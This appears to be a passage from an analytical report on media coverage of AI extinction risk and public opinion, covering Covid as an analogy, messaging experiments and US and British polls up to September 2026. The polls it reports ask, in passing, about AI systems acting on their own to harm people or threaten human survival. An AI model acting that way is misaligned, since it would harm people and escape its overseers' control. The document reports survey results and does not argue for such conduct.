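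Counting words is a rough method. One of the lists treated "administration" as a Republican word, so the count may have included mentions of the Food and Drug Administration. Hart and colleagues also found that the difference in language between the parties came mostly from differences between a Republican president and Democratic state governors, who were running different parts of the response. Journalists could hardly have covered a lockdown without mentioning the officials who ordered it.

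European studies found a similar pattern. *Expert voices in the news reporting of the coronavirus pandemic* found that politicians were the largest group of sources on every British broadcaster it examined, and that more than half of these politicians belonged to the governing party. *Politics overwhelms science in the Covid-19 pandemic* (Crabu, Giardullo and colleagues, 2021) bases the conclusion in its title on eight Italian newspapers.

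Journalists did choose well among the scientists they quoted, at least in Germany. In *Selected by expertise?*, Leidecker-Sandmann, Attar and Lehmkuhl examined three national publications and the news agency dpa. They expected standing among scientists to have little to do with who got quoted, because most earlier research suggested this. Their own previous study had found that only science desks chose experts by standing.

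They measured standing partly by the h-index. A scientist with an h-index of 20 has published 20 papers cited at least 20 times each. The average was 35 for the 126 biomedical experts in their Covid sample and 19 for the 104 experts in coverage of bird flu and swine flu. Some of that gap could come from the later date, since citations accumulate over time, but comparing experts with the average for their field allows for this. The median Covid expert had 29 citations per paper, close to the field's average of 28. The median expert in the earlier scares had 8, when the field's average was 19.

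Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues suggest that leading scientists made themselves available because the subject was so important. If so, scientists as well as reporters contributed to the improvement. They also warn that they could examine only a small part of the enormous coverage, and that such a sample would tend to pick up well-known scientists. About 1% of the 189 scientists in the sample, including the virologist Christian Drosten, accounted for 17% of all references to scientists.

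Nearly a third of the biomedical experts had no research record in virology or epidemiology. Some were practising doctors, who had good reason to talk about what was happening on their wards. A high h-index wouldn't have made them better at describing this, and a reporter couldn't have used one to judge whether a famous virologist knew anything about closing schools.

The argument over where the virus came from raised a different problem with eminent sources. In February 2020, 27 scientists published a letter in *The Lancet* condemning what they called conspiracy theories that the virus did not have a natural origin. Peter Daszak, who helped organise the letter, ran a group that had funded research at a laboratory in Wuhan. Critics later complained that science reporters had relied on a small circle of virologists, some with a professional interest in the answer, and had treated the possibility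 of a laboratory accident as absurd. The scientists' interest doesn't show that the virus escaped from a laboratory. To find out whether it did, reporters needed records and independent investigation, because expertise in viruses couldn't establish what had happened at a particular laboratory.

### Two programmes on one network

Early coverage seems to have affected what people did. *Opinions as Facts* (Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues, 2022) compared the two most popular opinion programmes on American cable news, *Hannity* and *Tucker Carlson Tonight*. They aired back to back on Fox News, and an analysis of their 2019 transcripts found them unusually similar, but their coverage of Covid-19 differed. By late January, Carlson was calling the virus a serious threat and blaming China for it. Sean Hannity barely mentioned it for most of February, then played it down and accused Democrats of exploiting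 it, until the two programmes converged in mid-March.

In a survey of 1,045 Fox viewers aged 55 or over, people who watched *Hannity* said they had begun taking precautions such as washing their hands more and avoiding crowds about four days later than other Fox viewers. Carlson's viewers said they had begun about three days earlier than other Fox viewers. The survey can't show that the programmes caused these differences, because people who didn't want to believe in the virus may have preferred Hannity.

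The researchers therefore looked for something that changed how many people saw each programme but was unrelated to what those people thought of it. They used the habit of having the television on at a particular hour, which leads many more people to see *Hannity* where Fox is popular. Suppose that in one area ten more televisions in every hundred are on when *Hannity* starts than in another area. If Fox has 10% of the audience in both, about one extra household in a hundred will see *Hannity* in the first area. If Fox has 40% in both, about four will.

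Places where people watch television later may differ in ways that affect how the virus spreads, and so may places where Fox is popular. The researchers controlled for each factor separately and used only the additional effect of the two together. They measured late viewing among households watching other channels, and Fox's popularity at other times of the evening, so that neither measure would reflect a liking for Hannity himself. The result would be misleading only if something else made the virus spread especially well in places with both late viewing and a large Fox audience. The researchers looked for such differences in income, age, health, politics and attitudes to science, and found none that were statistically significant.

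Areas pushed towards *Hannity* in this way had more cases and deaths. A simpler comparison, without the viewing-habit method, found that a fairly large difference in the programmes' relative audiences (one standard deviation) was associated with 2% more deaths by 21 March and 9% more by 11 April. The timing also fits, since the effect on cases levelled off in mid-March, when the programmes had begun to agree, and the effect on deaths followed about two weeks later.

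Neither presenter was an expert, and for much of February experts such as Fauci were suggesting that the virus would probably be contained. Carlson was closer to the truth than those experts. But his account suited his existing hostility to China, and he later gave airtime to a virologist who claimed that the Chinese Communist Party had made the virus as a weapon. His being right in February gave viewers little reason to trust him on that claim.

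### Covid as an analogy for AI

On 10 February 2026 Matt Shumer, an AI entrepreneur, published an essay on X called "Something Big Is Happening". Shumer asked readers to think back to February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus and anyone stockpiling toilet paper seemed odd. He thought AI was in the same "this seems overblown" phase, but of something much bigger than Covid. The essay had 75 million views by X's count.

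The essay became news partly because journalists found it convincing. A Fox News media columnist, who called its author, Shumer, "Shuman" throughout, wrote that it had changed his mind about the subject and that its measured tone made it more credible. People who can't check an essay's content judge it by its tone. Max Read had followed the industry long enough to recall, in *A.I.'s pandemic moment*, that Shumer had last attracted this much attention with claims about a language model that Read calls fraudulent.

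Shumer was writing mainly about jobs, and predicted that AI would take over significant parts of any work done on a screen. Covid is a reasonable comparison for a sudden disruption that most people survive, but an odd one for extinction. Read noticed this, and thought the metaphor's popularity was a sign that people's expectations were becoming more moderate, since the pandemic changed the world without ending it. He wrote that one heard less about an existential "singularity" than before. That remained true for about seven months, until Coxon resigned. Read preferred to compare AI with deindustrialisation or the internet, which took decades and changed social life in ways that economic statistics didn't capture.

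The technology talk show TBPN replied the day after Shumer's essay appeared. In *AI Is Not Covid*, Coogan objected that epidemics don't grow exponentially forever. They follow an S-shaped logistic curve because the virus runs out of people to infect. In the simplest version, the growth rate is the starting rate multiplied by 1 − N/K, where N is the number of people infected so far and K is the number who will eventually be infected. If K is a million, the growth rate is still 99% of the starting rate when 10,000 people have been infected. It has halved by 500,000 and approaches zero near a million.

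The mathematics is right, but it would have been little comfort in February 2020. At 10,000 cases nobody could have told the S-curve from an exponential one, and millions of people could still die before Covid's curve flattened. AI's progress may also level off at some point, but that doesn't help unless you know whether it will do so before or after the systems become dangerous. John Coogan doesn't claim to know, and he points out that AI uses less than 1% of humanity's energy, which leaves plenty of room to grow. He expects a series of S-curves, with bottlenecks that give people time to adjust.

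Coogan's better objection is that warning everyone at once made sense for Covid, which anyone could catch, but AI that mostly writes software will affect programmers long before surgeons or teachers. He doesn't expect it to take most people by surprise. This is a good objection to Shumer's argument about jobs but not to Coxon's argument, because a superintelligence that killed everyone would not affect one profession long before another.

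The comparison has a further weakness for extinction, because nobody can test Hubinger's estimate the way experts could test their early judgments about Covid-19. By late January 2020, doctors could count cases in Wuhan, sequence the virus and learn from a century of earlier pandemics. Experts who reasoned badly from SARS could find out within weeks that they were wrong. Alexander's advice still applies, since it was meant for people without proof, but they have to start from a much less reliable estimate.

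People who compare AI with Covid have also picked a warning that came true. In 2005 and 2006, newspapers were full of speculation about a bird flu pandemic that didn't arrive, and the million Ebola cases Tufekci wrote about never happened. A writer who began an essay about AI with "Think back to 2005" could argue just as honestly that the alarm will pass.

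## Experiments on what AI risk messages do to readers

Article counts and polls can't show whether warnings about AI change people's minds. People who follow stories about extinction may have been worried already, and if worry rises after a week of such stories, the cause may be the events behind them. Experiments avoid these problems by assigning people at random to read about extinction or something else, which makes the groups alike on average in age, politics and earlier fears. Any later difference that is too large to be chance must then come from the reading. Corbett and Durfee used this method with stories about global warming. Bursztyn and colleagues couldn't assign people to watch a particular Fox News presenter, so they looked for a substitute for random assignment in people's viewing habits.

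In the best experiments on AI, reading about extinction makes people somewhat more worried about it, without clearly making them less worried about bias or job losses. Yet when researchers ask people which messages about AI they find most compelling, those about extinction come last.

### Three experiments on distraction

By mid-2023, critics commonly argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from AI's present harms. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the headline of a *Nature* editorial from that year, which called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses in advance so that they couldn't choose convenient ones afterwards.

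The first study ran in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. All participants came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, and nobody could take part twice.

One group saw five headlines and their opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group saw five about immediate harms, a third saw five about benefits, and a control group saw none. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing would be similar across topics.

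Participants then judged existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. In the first study, they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome "or be capable of causing" it. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed likelihood with impact, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The third study included all three questions.

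The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings, in points on the scale. A low adjusted P value means that chance is an unlikely explanation for the change, even after allowing for the number of hypotheses. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 of them, so without the adjustment, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
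|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
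| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A change of 0.28 on a five-point scale is equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving up one step while the rest stay where they were. That is a noticeable effect for five headlines, and the third study found one of almost the same size. But on the ten-point version of the question, the effect was only about half as large relative to the scale, and it was no longer statistically significant after the adjustment. So even the finding that extinction headlines raise fear of extinction is less solid than the article's abstract makes it sound.

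If these headlines distracted people from immediate harms, the ratings of those harms should have fallen, but six of the seven changes are upward. In the first study, people who had read about extinction thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms. The only drop, of 0.42 in the second study, just missed the threshold. It is evidence for distraction, but the third study, which found a small rise, counts for more because it had more participants and each of them rated every statement instead of one picked at random.

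The article's title still overstates the finding a little, because not finding consistent evidence of distraction doesn't prove there is none. The third study's figures imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for the change in the perceived impact of immediate harms. This makes a large loss of concern unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one. Emma Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

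People were also more worried about immediate harms to begin with. Participants in the third study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential risks, and more likely to do so, even if they had just read about extinction. Yet they rated the impact of the two kinds of risk as roughly equal. This is probably because people give a high rating to anything that sounds serious, not because they think biased software matters about as much as human extinction. If so, the impact question is a poor guide to how they would weigh one danger against another.

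### Newsrooms and legislatures

Participants could raise one rating without lowering another. Editors and legislators have less freedom because front-page space and time for committee hearings are limited. A newspaper that runs an extinction story may drop one about facial recognition without its readers knowing. Hoes and Gilardi's control group saw no headlines, so a comparison with that group can't measure what readers lose when one story replaces another.

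The exposure was also brief. Participants saw five headlines in a survey, whereas people encountered the September 2026 coverage for days on television, on their phones and in conversation. Participants could also report concern on a scale without having to act on it. Hoes and Gilardi measured whether participants would support and sign a petition for responsible AI development, but the main text of their article does not report the result.

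*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, treats their finding only as evidence that talk of existential risk does not distract individuals. It leaves open whether such talk affects funding, regulators' attention or who is consulted as an expert. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

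A philosophical analysis, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), finds the political version of the hypothesis largely unsupported. Attention to immediate harms has not fallen as talk of existential risk has spread, and in some cases it has grown. This is good evidence that existential risk hasn't displaced immediate harms. But attention to immediate harms might have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction, and researchers can't test this by randomly assigning which legislatures hear about it.

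### Before-and-after tests

Researchers had tried to measure the effect of extinction warnings before Hoes and Gilardi. In 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* reported surveys of 500 American and Dutch participants in ten groups of 50. Each group saw one item, such as a video of Elon Musk, a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's warning or an article from Vox or the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, before and after seeing the item. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had more effect than articles. The organisation, which exists to raise awareness of such risks, counted the increase as a success.

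Every participant saw a warning, so nobody knows how much the estimates would have risen without one. Someone who gives a number, watches Musk deliver his "LAST WARNING" and then gets the same question again can guess that a higher number is expected. If people who watched a cookery video instead had raised their estimates by 3 points, just from thinking about the question twice, the warnings would account for about 4 of the 7 points.

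Participants also listed the events they thought most likely to cause human extinction, and the Observatory counted awareness as having increased if AI moved up a person's list or appeared on it for the first time. Awareness rose in 26% of participants in the least effective survey and 64% in the most effective, with an average of 40%. Groups of 50 are too small to show which item worked best. If all ten items had worked equally well, chance would typically have spread the results over about 20 percentage points, roughly half the spread that the Observatory found. The scoring is also flawed because a person who moved AI down the list counted as showing "no effect". If people had changed their lists at random, the Observatory would still have recorded some increased awareness and no decrease to offset it.

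*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people at a Harvard talk by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares based the talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him. Of about 180 people who came, 89 answered the same questions before and after. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI companies went largely unhindered, rose from 50% to 70%. The mean rose by only 6 percentage points, and 54 of the 89 didn't change their answer. The median rose more because people chose from broad bands, and it moved from one band to the next.

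People who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about it raised theirs, while none of the ten self-described experts did and two lowered theirs. Before the talk, the experts' estimates had been about as high as everyone else's, so the experts may already have heard its arguments. Nirit Weiss-Blatt could instead take the result as a sign that knowledge protects people from alarm. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports the opposite pattern among AI researchers, in which those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. Neither result separates the effect of learning about the subject from the effect of whatever made people curious about it.

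In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major societal harms. Afterwards, these readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and trusted safety testing less. Their answers about humans losing control of AI were inconclusive, perhaps because the researchers used different questions before and after. Another 718 people read neutral explanations of AI and would have provided a better comparison, but the researchers compared the Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers.

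Journalists are often criticized for describing software as if it were a person. The researchers used the 718 readers to test whether this matters. Half the explanations had phrases such as "how they think and make the decisions they do", and the other half had flatter wording. The wording made little or no difference to what readers believed. Removing such phrases from a story about extinction may make it more accurate, but probably won't make readers much calmer.

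### Alarm and trust in journalism

Alarming stories may also affect what readers think of the press. In *A Beacon of Trustworthiness in a Sea of Disinformation*, Dobber, Hameleers and colleagues (2025) expected that people who read about AI's power to fake news would become unsure what was true and turn to professional journalists for help. In June 2023 they randomly assigned 658 Dutch adults to read one of six articles. Five were about generative AI and disinformation, ranging from neutral to alarmist, and the sixth was about older workers.

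Readers of the alarmist article trusted journalism 0.44 points less, on a seven-point scale, than readers of the article about older workers. An article that stressed what society stood to lose lowered trust by 0.35 points. Neither article made readers significantly less certain about what was true, and neither affected how much news they planned to read or pay for.

Newsrooms shouldn't conclude too much from this. The alarmist article didn't differ significantly from the neutral one about AI, so some of the loss of trust may come from reading about fake news at all. Dobber and colleagues also compared five articles with the control on half a dozen outcomes, so one or two significant results are likely by chance. Finally, a story about faked photographs gives people an obvious reason to doubt what they see in the news, whereas a story about superintelligence gives them much less reason to,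 unless they think the journalist is exaggerating.

### Jobs, children and extinction

In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested which messages might get people to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly selected messages and chose the most and least compelling. Having to choose prevents people from rating everything highly, as Hoes and Gilardi's participants may have done when rating impact.

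Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Messages about inequality, mental health and extinction did poorly. Extinction had the lowest score overall and came last or second to last in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six. Weapons of mass destruction are also a catastrophic risk, so the result doesn't show that people ignore catastrophes in general. Three messages per theme are also too few to judge a theme reliably. One badly received line about an AI therapist pulled down the score for mental health.

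Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners as well as researchers. They work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they say they aim to mobilise the public to demand policies against AI risk. They take the danger of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about it to fail. But most of their paper argues that such messages were bound to fail, and the test supports the strategy they recommend.

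They offer three psychological reasons: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The test can't show whether any of these is right. The first fits badly with the success of the messages about children, since focus group participants kept bringing up teenagers who had killed themselves after using chatbots. The third fits better, because a parent can imagine losing a child far more easily than human extinction.

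A ranking also can't show whether any of the messages works, because it could come out the same whether all 18 would lead people to contact their representative or none would. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes tests on 7,867 Americans in 2022 and 2023 in which some participants read no message, so researchers could see whether each message had an effect. Those messages were about bias in AI, and nobody seems to have published a similar test comparing messages about extinction with messages about jobs.

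### Who delivers the warning

The argument over expert sources depends partly on whether readers care who is speaking. Ball objects that journalists treat people who build AI as authorities on where it is heading, but this objection matters less if calling someone an expert doesn't affect readers. The cleanest experiment suggests that the expert label has very little effect, although the experiment was about AI's energy use.

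Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans either no text or a short one about AI and the environment. The texts were either favourable or unfavourable, and credited their claims to either a scientist's work or a news article. On a scale from −100 to 100, unfavourable texts lowered ratings of AI's environmental impact by 28 points when the source was a scientist and by 30 when it was a news article. The source made a significant difference to only one of many outcomes, the appeal of an AI-enabled fridge, and that result could easily be due to chance.

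The two versions differed by only a few words, and many readers may have assumed the news article was reporting a scientist's work anyway. A named professor on a stage and a named executive with shares to sell would be a much stronger contrast. The text also included figures for electricity use, which gave readers something besides the source's reputation to judge by, whereas Evan Hubinger's estimate rested mostly on who he was.

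In *Expertise and emotion*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) showed 102 Chinese students invented posts criticising AI, under profiles that looked either expert or inexpert. Critical posts from apparent experts made AI seem more useful and easier to use than similar posts from apparent non-experts did. Emotional wording affected the students' anxiety about AI regardless of how expert the writer looked.

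The result is strange and the sample is small, but it bears on the accusation that warnings from insiders work as advertising. If an expert's complaint can make a product seem more useful, an expert's fear might make it seem more powerful. The experiment can't show whether this effect is stronger for company insiders than for independent academics, because Liu and colleagues drew their experts from both groups, along with people who recommend AI tools online.

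Zhang (2026), in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, describes an experiment from April 2026 in which 635 Chinese adults read a mock social media post about an AI risk. Each participant saw the post attributed at random to scientists, an AI company, the traditional media, the government, a popular science commentator or an AI. The published description includes the design and data but no findings. With about 106 people per source, the experiment could detect a fairly large difference in credibility but would probably miss a small one.

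Scientists may be less persuasive about AI than about other subjects. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) found that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because of doubts about one aspect of their prudence. But opinions of AI scientists were less divided by party. Before President Trump's "hoax" posts, Dror Walter told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that AI had not become politicised in the United States, "at least not yet".

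Some evidence suggests that a concrete event persuades people better than warnings from famous people. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which people turned a dial to react to a script. In July 2026 the script cited warnings from Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives didn't. In August the researchers replaced these warnings with an account of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants hadn't heard of it, many were horrified, and catastrophic risk no longer struck them as implausible scaremongering.

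Engagious didn't assign people to the two scripts at random, and it changed other parts of the script too. For instance, the August script included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. The report gives no figures for the size of the shift. Still, if the break-in did make the difference, Trippenbach and colleagues' ranking from the previous October may be out of date. That would also support *Scientific American*'s choice to build its September article around recorded incidents, though a vivid incident might persuade people of more than it proves.

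No published experiment appears to have shown people the same extinction warning while randomly attributing it to an academic, a current AI company employee, a former one or a journalist. Such an experiment would be inexpensive and could show whether ABC's mistake in calling Hubinger a former researcher mattered to viewers. It could also show whether a warning from inside a company makes people more afraid of its product, more impressed by it, or both.

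### Concern without action

Hoes and Gilardi found that extinction headlines raise concern, and Trippenbach and colleagues found that extinction messages rank last. These results are compatible because the first study measured a change in belief and the second measured a preference between messages. Suppose an extinction message persuades five people in a hundred to write to their representative, and a message about jobs persuades nine. Both messages work, but people who had to choose between them would still tend to choose the one about jobs.

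Before people act on a danger they believe in, they also need something to do and some hope that it will help. Forlini complained that Jacob Coxon's posts gave the public nothing to act on, and short messages about the end of humanity usually have the same problem. Somebody who loses a job to software can at least demand retraining or a limit on its use. In Engagious' first round, participants backed six specific measures, including a compulsory "kill switch" and government testing of AI systems, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Campaigners may therefore be able to win support for rules meant to prevent extinction without frightening people about it.

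Even jobs, the strongest theme, may not lead people to act. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw the threat from AI as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

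## Opinion polls and the volume of coverage

Hoes and Gilardi measured how five headlines affected people's answers within a single survey. To measure how years of coverage have affected a whole country's opinion, researchers need polls that repeat a question in the same words. YouGov, a polling company, has repeatedly asked people in the United States the same question about extinction since April 2023. Concern was lower by the end of 2024 than during the first wave of coverage, and it had partly recovered by the middle of 2025. Polls published after 8 September 2026 found a lot of concern, but they don't show how much of it was new.

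### One question since 2023

YouGov has repeatedly asked people how concerned they are about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race. The first poll, *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), surveyed 20,810 adults on 3 April, twelve days after the pause letter, and found 19% very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. A smaller poll the following week found 18% and 28%. YouGov asked again that November. MarketingProfs, a marketing site, reports the result from late 2024, and YouGov (2025) reports the next two.

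| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 43% |

Concern about extinction was slightly lower in November than in April, even though the Center for AI Safety's statement and *TIME*'s "THE END OF HUMANITY" cover both came between the second poll and the third. This suggests that extinction stories don't steadily raise the public's fear of extinction. The pause letter may have raised the April figures, since YouGov first asked the question after the letter appeared, but if so, the effect faded.

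Small changes in the table mean little. The June 2025 poll had 1,112 respondents and a margin of error of about 4 points, and chance alone can put two polls of that size 5 or 6 points apart. The rise from 37% to 43% is barely large enough to take seriously. The fall from 46% to 36% is much harder to explain by chance.

The word "concerned" is also easy to read too much into. In the second April poll, YouGov asked about nine possible causes of extinction, and AI came fifth. About two thirds of respondents were concerned about nuclear weapons, and the same share about a world war. A quarter were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end the human race.

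### Why similar questions don't make a series

People criticised the first April poll because respondents had just read a question about the pause letter, which mentioned fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". For the second poll, YouGov moved that question to the end. The poll first asked about the end of humanity in general, then listed AI alongside eight other causes. It also offered the answer that AI couldn't possibly wipe out humanity, which 10% chose. The total was again 46%, so the surrounding questions made little difference in this case.

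Changing the question greatly affects the results. Later that month Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in effective altruism, surveyed 2,444 Americans and weighted the results to match the adult population. The table compares its results with YouGov's.

| What Americans said in April 2023 | Share | Pollster |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% | YouGov |
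| AI at least somewhat likely to end the human race, no time limit | 44% | YouGov |
| Worry at least a fair amount in daily life about AI's negative effects | 28% | Rethink Priorities |
| Extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years | 22% | Rethink Priorities |
| Extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years | 9% | Rethink Priorities |
| AI is the single most likely cause of human extinction | 4% | Rethink Priorities |

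All of these figures describe the same country in the same month. A journalist who compared the 9% with a later poll that used YouGov's question could wrongly report a surge in public fear. Rethink Priorities points out that people who say they are "concerned" may mean that they think extinction is probable, that they think it would be terrible, or that they feel anxious about it. A question without a time limit also lets people consider the very distant future.

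Naming a danger can raise concern about it. Early in the second April poll, before it mentioned any causes, 43% of respondents were concerned that the human race might end. Later in the poll, 66% were concerned that nuclear weapons would end it. These answers are inconsistent, because anyone worried that nuclear weapons will end the human race should also be worried that it might end. News stories about AI and extinction may also raise concern by bringing to mind a danger that people wouldn't have thought of unprompted.

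Poll results also depend on the answers offered. In early March 2026, YouGov (2026) offered "equally positive and negative" as a middle answer about AI's effects on society, and 16% of Americans expected mainly positive effects. About three weeks later, YouGov (2026) offered "neither positive nor negative" instead, and 31% expected positive effects. The negative share hardly differed, at 47% and 46%. The change in the middle answer, rather than a change in opinion, presumably explains most of the increase in positive answers.

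### What had changed before September 2026

Poll questions about AI in general go back a little further. The share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Ryazanov and colleagues found that the number of articles about AI rose more than sixfold over roughly the same period, so coverage and concern increased together. But millions of people also first tried ChatGPT in those months. Since then Pew's figure has barely moved, with 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026.

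YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) asked Britons to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. The share choosing robots or AI had risen 10 points from 5% in 2016. YouGov called the increase "no surprise" given the headlines about extinction, but this poll, too, can't separate the effect of the headlines from the effect of the arrival of the chatbots they were about.

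In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 39% of respondents said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025 and almost back to the 40% of 2023. The increase was largest among adults under 30, from 36% to 47%. The share of that age group who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs also rose, from 62% to 75%, which suggests that concern about jobs contributed more to the change than concern about extinction. Semafor reported the results in late July, more than a month before Jacob Coxon resigned.

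YouGov recorded an earlier shift on a different question. The share of Americans who expected AI's effects on society to be negative rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, and was 46% in spring 2026. Attributing public pessimism in September 2026 to that month's news would overlook this rise, which happened more than a year earlier.

### Believing in extinction and ranking it

*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters by The Argument, an American magazine, between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as one of their top two issues.

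Judging by the figures, only about 2% of voters both thought AI would probably wipe out humanity and ranked it among their top two political issues. That is roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely, compared with 5% or 6% of everybody else. The belief seems to have made people barely more likely to prioritise AI.

"Don't care" is too harsh a description. A voter who put AI third, after prices and health care, would count as not caring, and so would one who expects extinction in 300 years. People may also think politicians can't do anything about the risk. In Rethink Priorities' survey, expecting AI to do more harm than good was more strongly associated with everyday worry than expecting extinction was. Rethink Priorities suggests that people can picture a lost job more easily than the end of the species, which fits the rankings Trippenbach and colleagues obtained two years later.

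Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical until people see the effects in their own lives. Voters in the poll opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, already the most exposed to AI. Jain also compares AI with abortion. Polls had shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but they didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the results with Jain, fears that only a crisis would make AI a priority.

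By June 2026 the press had been reporting warnings of extinction for three years, and a quarter of voters thought extinction was likely, but only 6% put AI near the top of their list of priorities. That low figure makes it hard to argue that extinction stories had taken over the public agenda or crowded out other issues.

### Polls after 8 September

On 15 September, a week after Coxon's resignation, NPR's *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* (Brumfiel, 2026) said fears of AI wiping out humanity were surging. The next day, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reported a poll in which about two thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) covered a Politico poll in which most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity.

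"Now terrified" implies that people are very frightened and that they weren't before. Their thinking that AI could destroy humanity doesn't establish either. When YouGov let people choose several words for their feelings about AI that spring, 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 23% "scared". Some of them may have become much more frightened by September, but a question about risk wouldn't show that.

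The highest figure came from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. It found that 38% of Americans were very concerned, and another 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The total of 73% was far above the 43% in YouGov's poll of June 2025. Much of the gap may come from the wording. YouGov asked about the possibility that AI will end the human race, and someone could easily be concerned about a potential threat to survival without being concerned about that.

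Quinnipiac repeated one question from before the September coverage, about AI's effect on people's day-to-day lives. It found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good, which it described as little changed since March. The March poll had already reported that a growing number of people held this view, so the increase came before the September coverage, and the weeks of extinction stories made no noticeable difference. But this result doesn't rule out a rise in concern about extinction, because people can reasonably think that AI might eventually kill everyone and still expect it to be useful in their daily lives now.

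YouGov asked its extinction question again in September. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If liberals are about a quarter of adults, the increase among them alone would raise the national figure by roughly 5 points. This is the best evidence that concern about extinction has grown, but the growth could have come at any time in the three years since 2023.

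YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll of 18–21 September, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in Britain that week. Both concern AI's risks or impact in general, which many respondents will take to mean jobs, fraud or children. Even in the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans did worry that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but most wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

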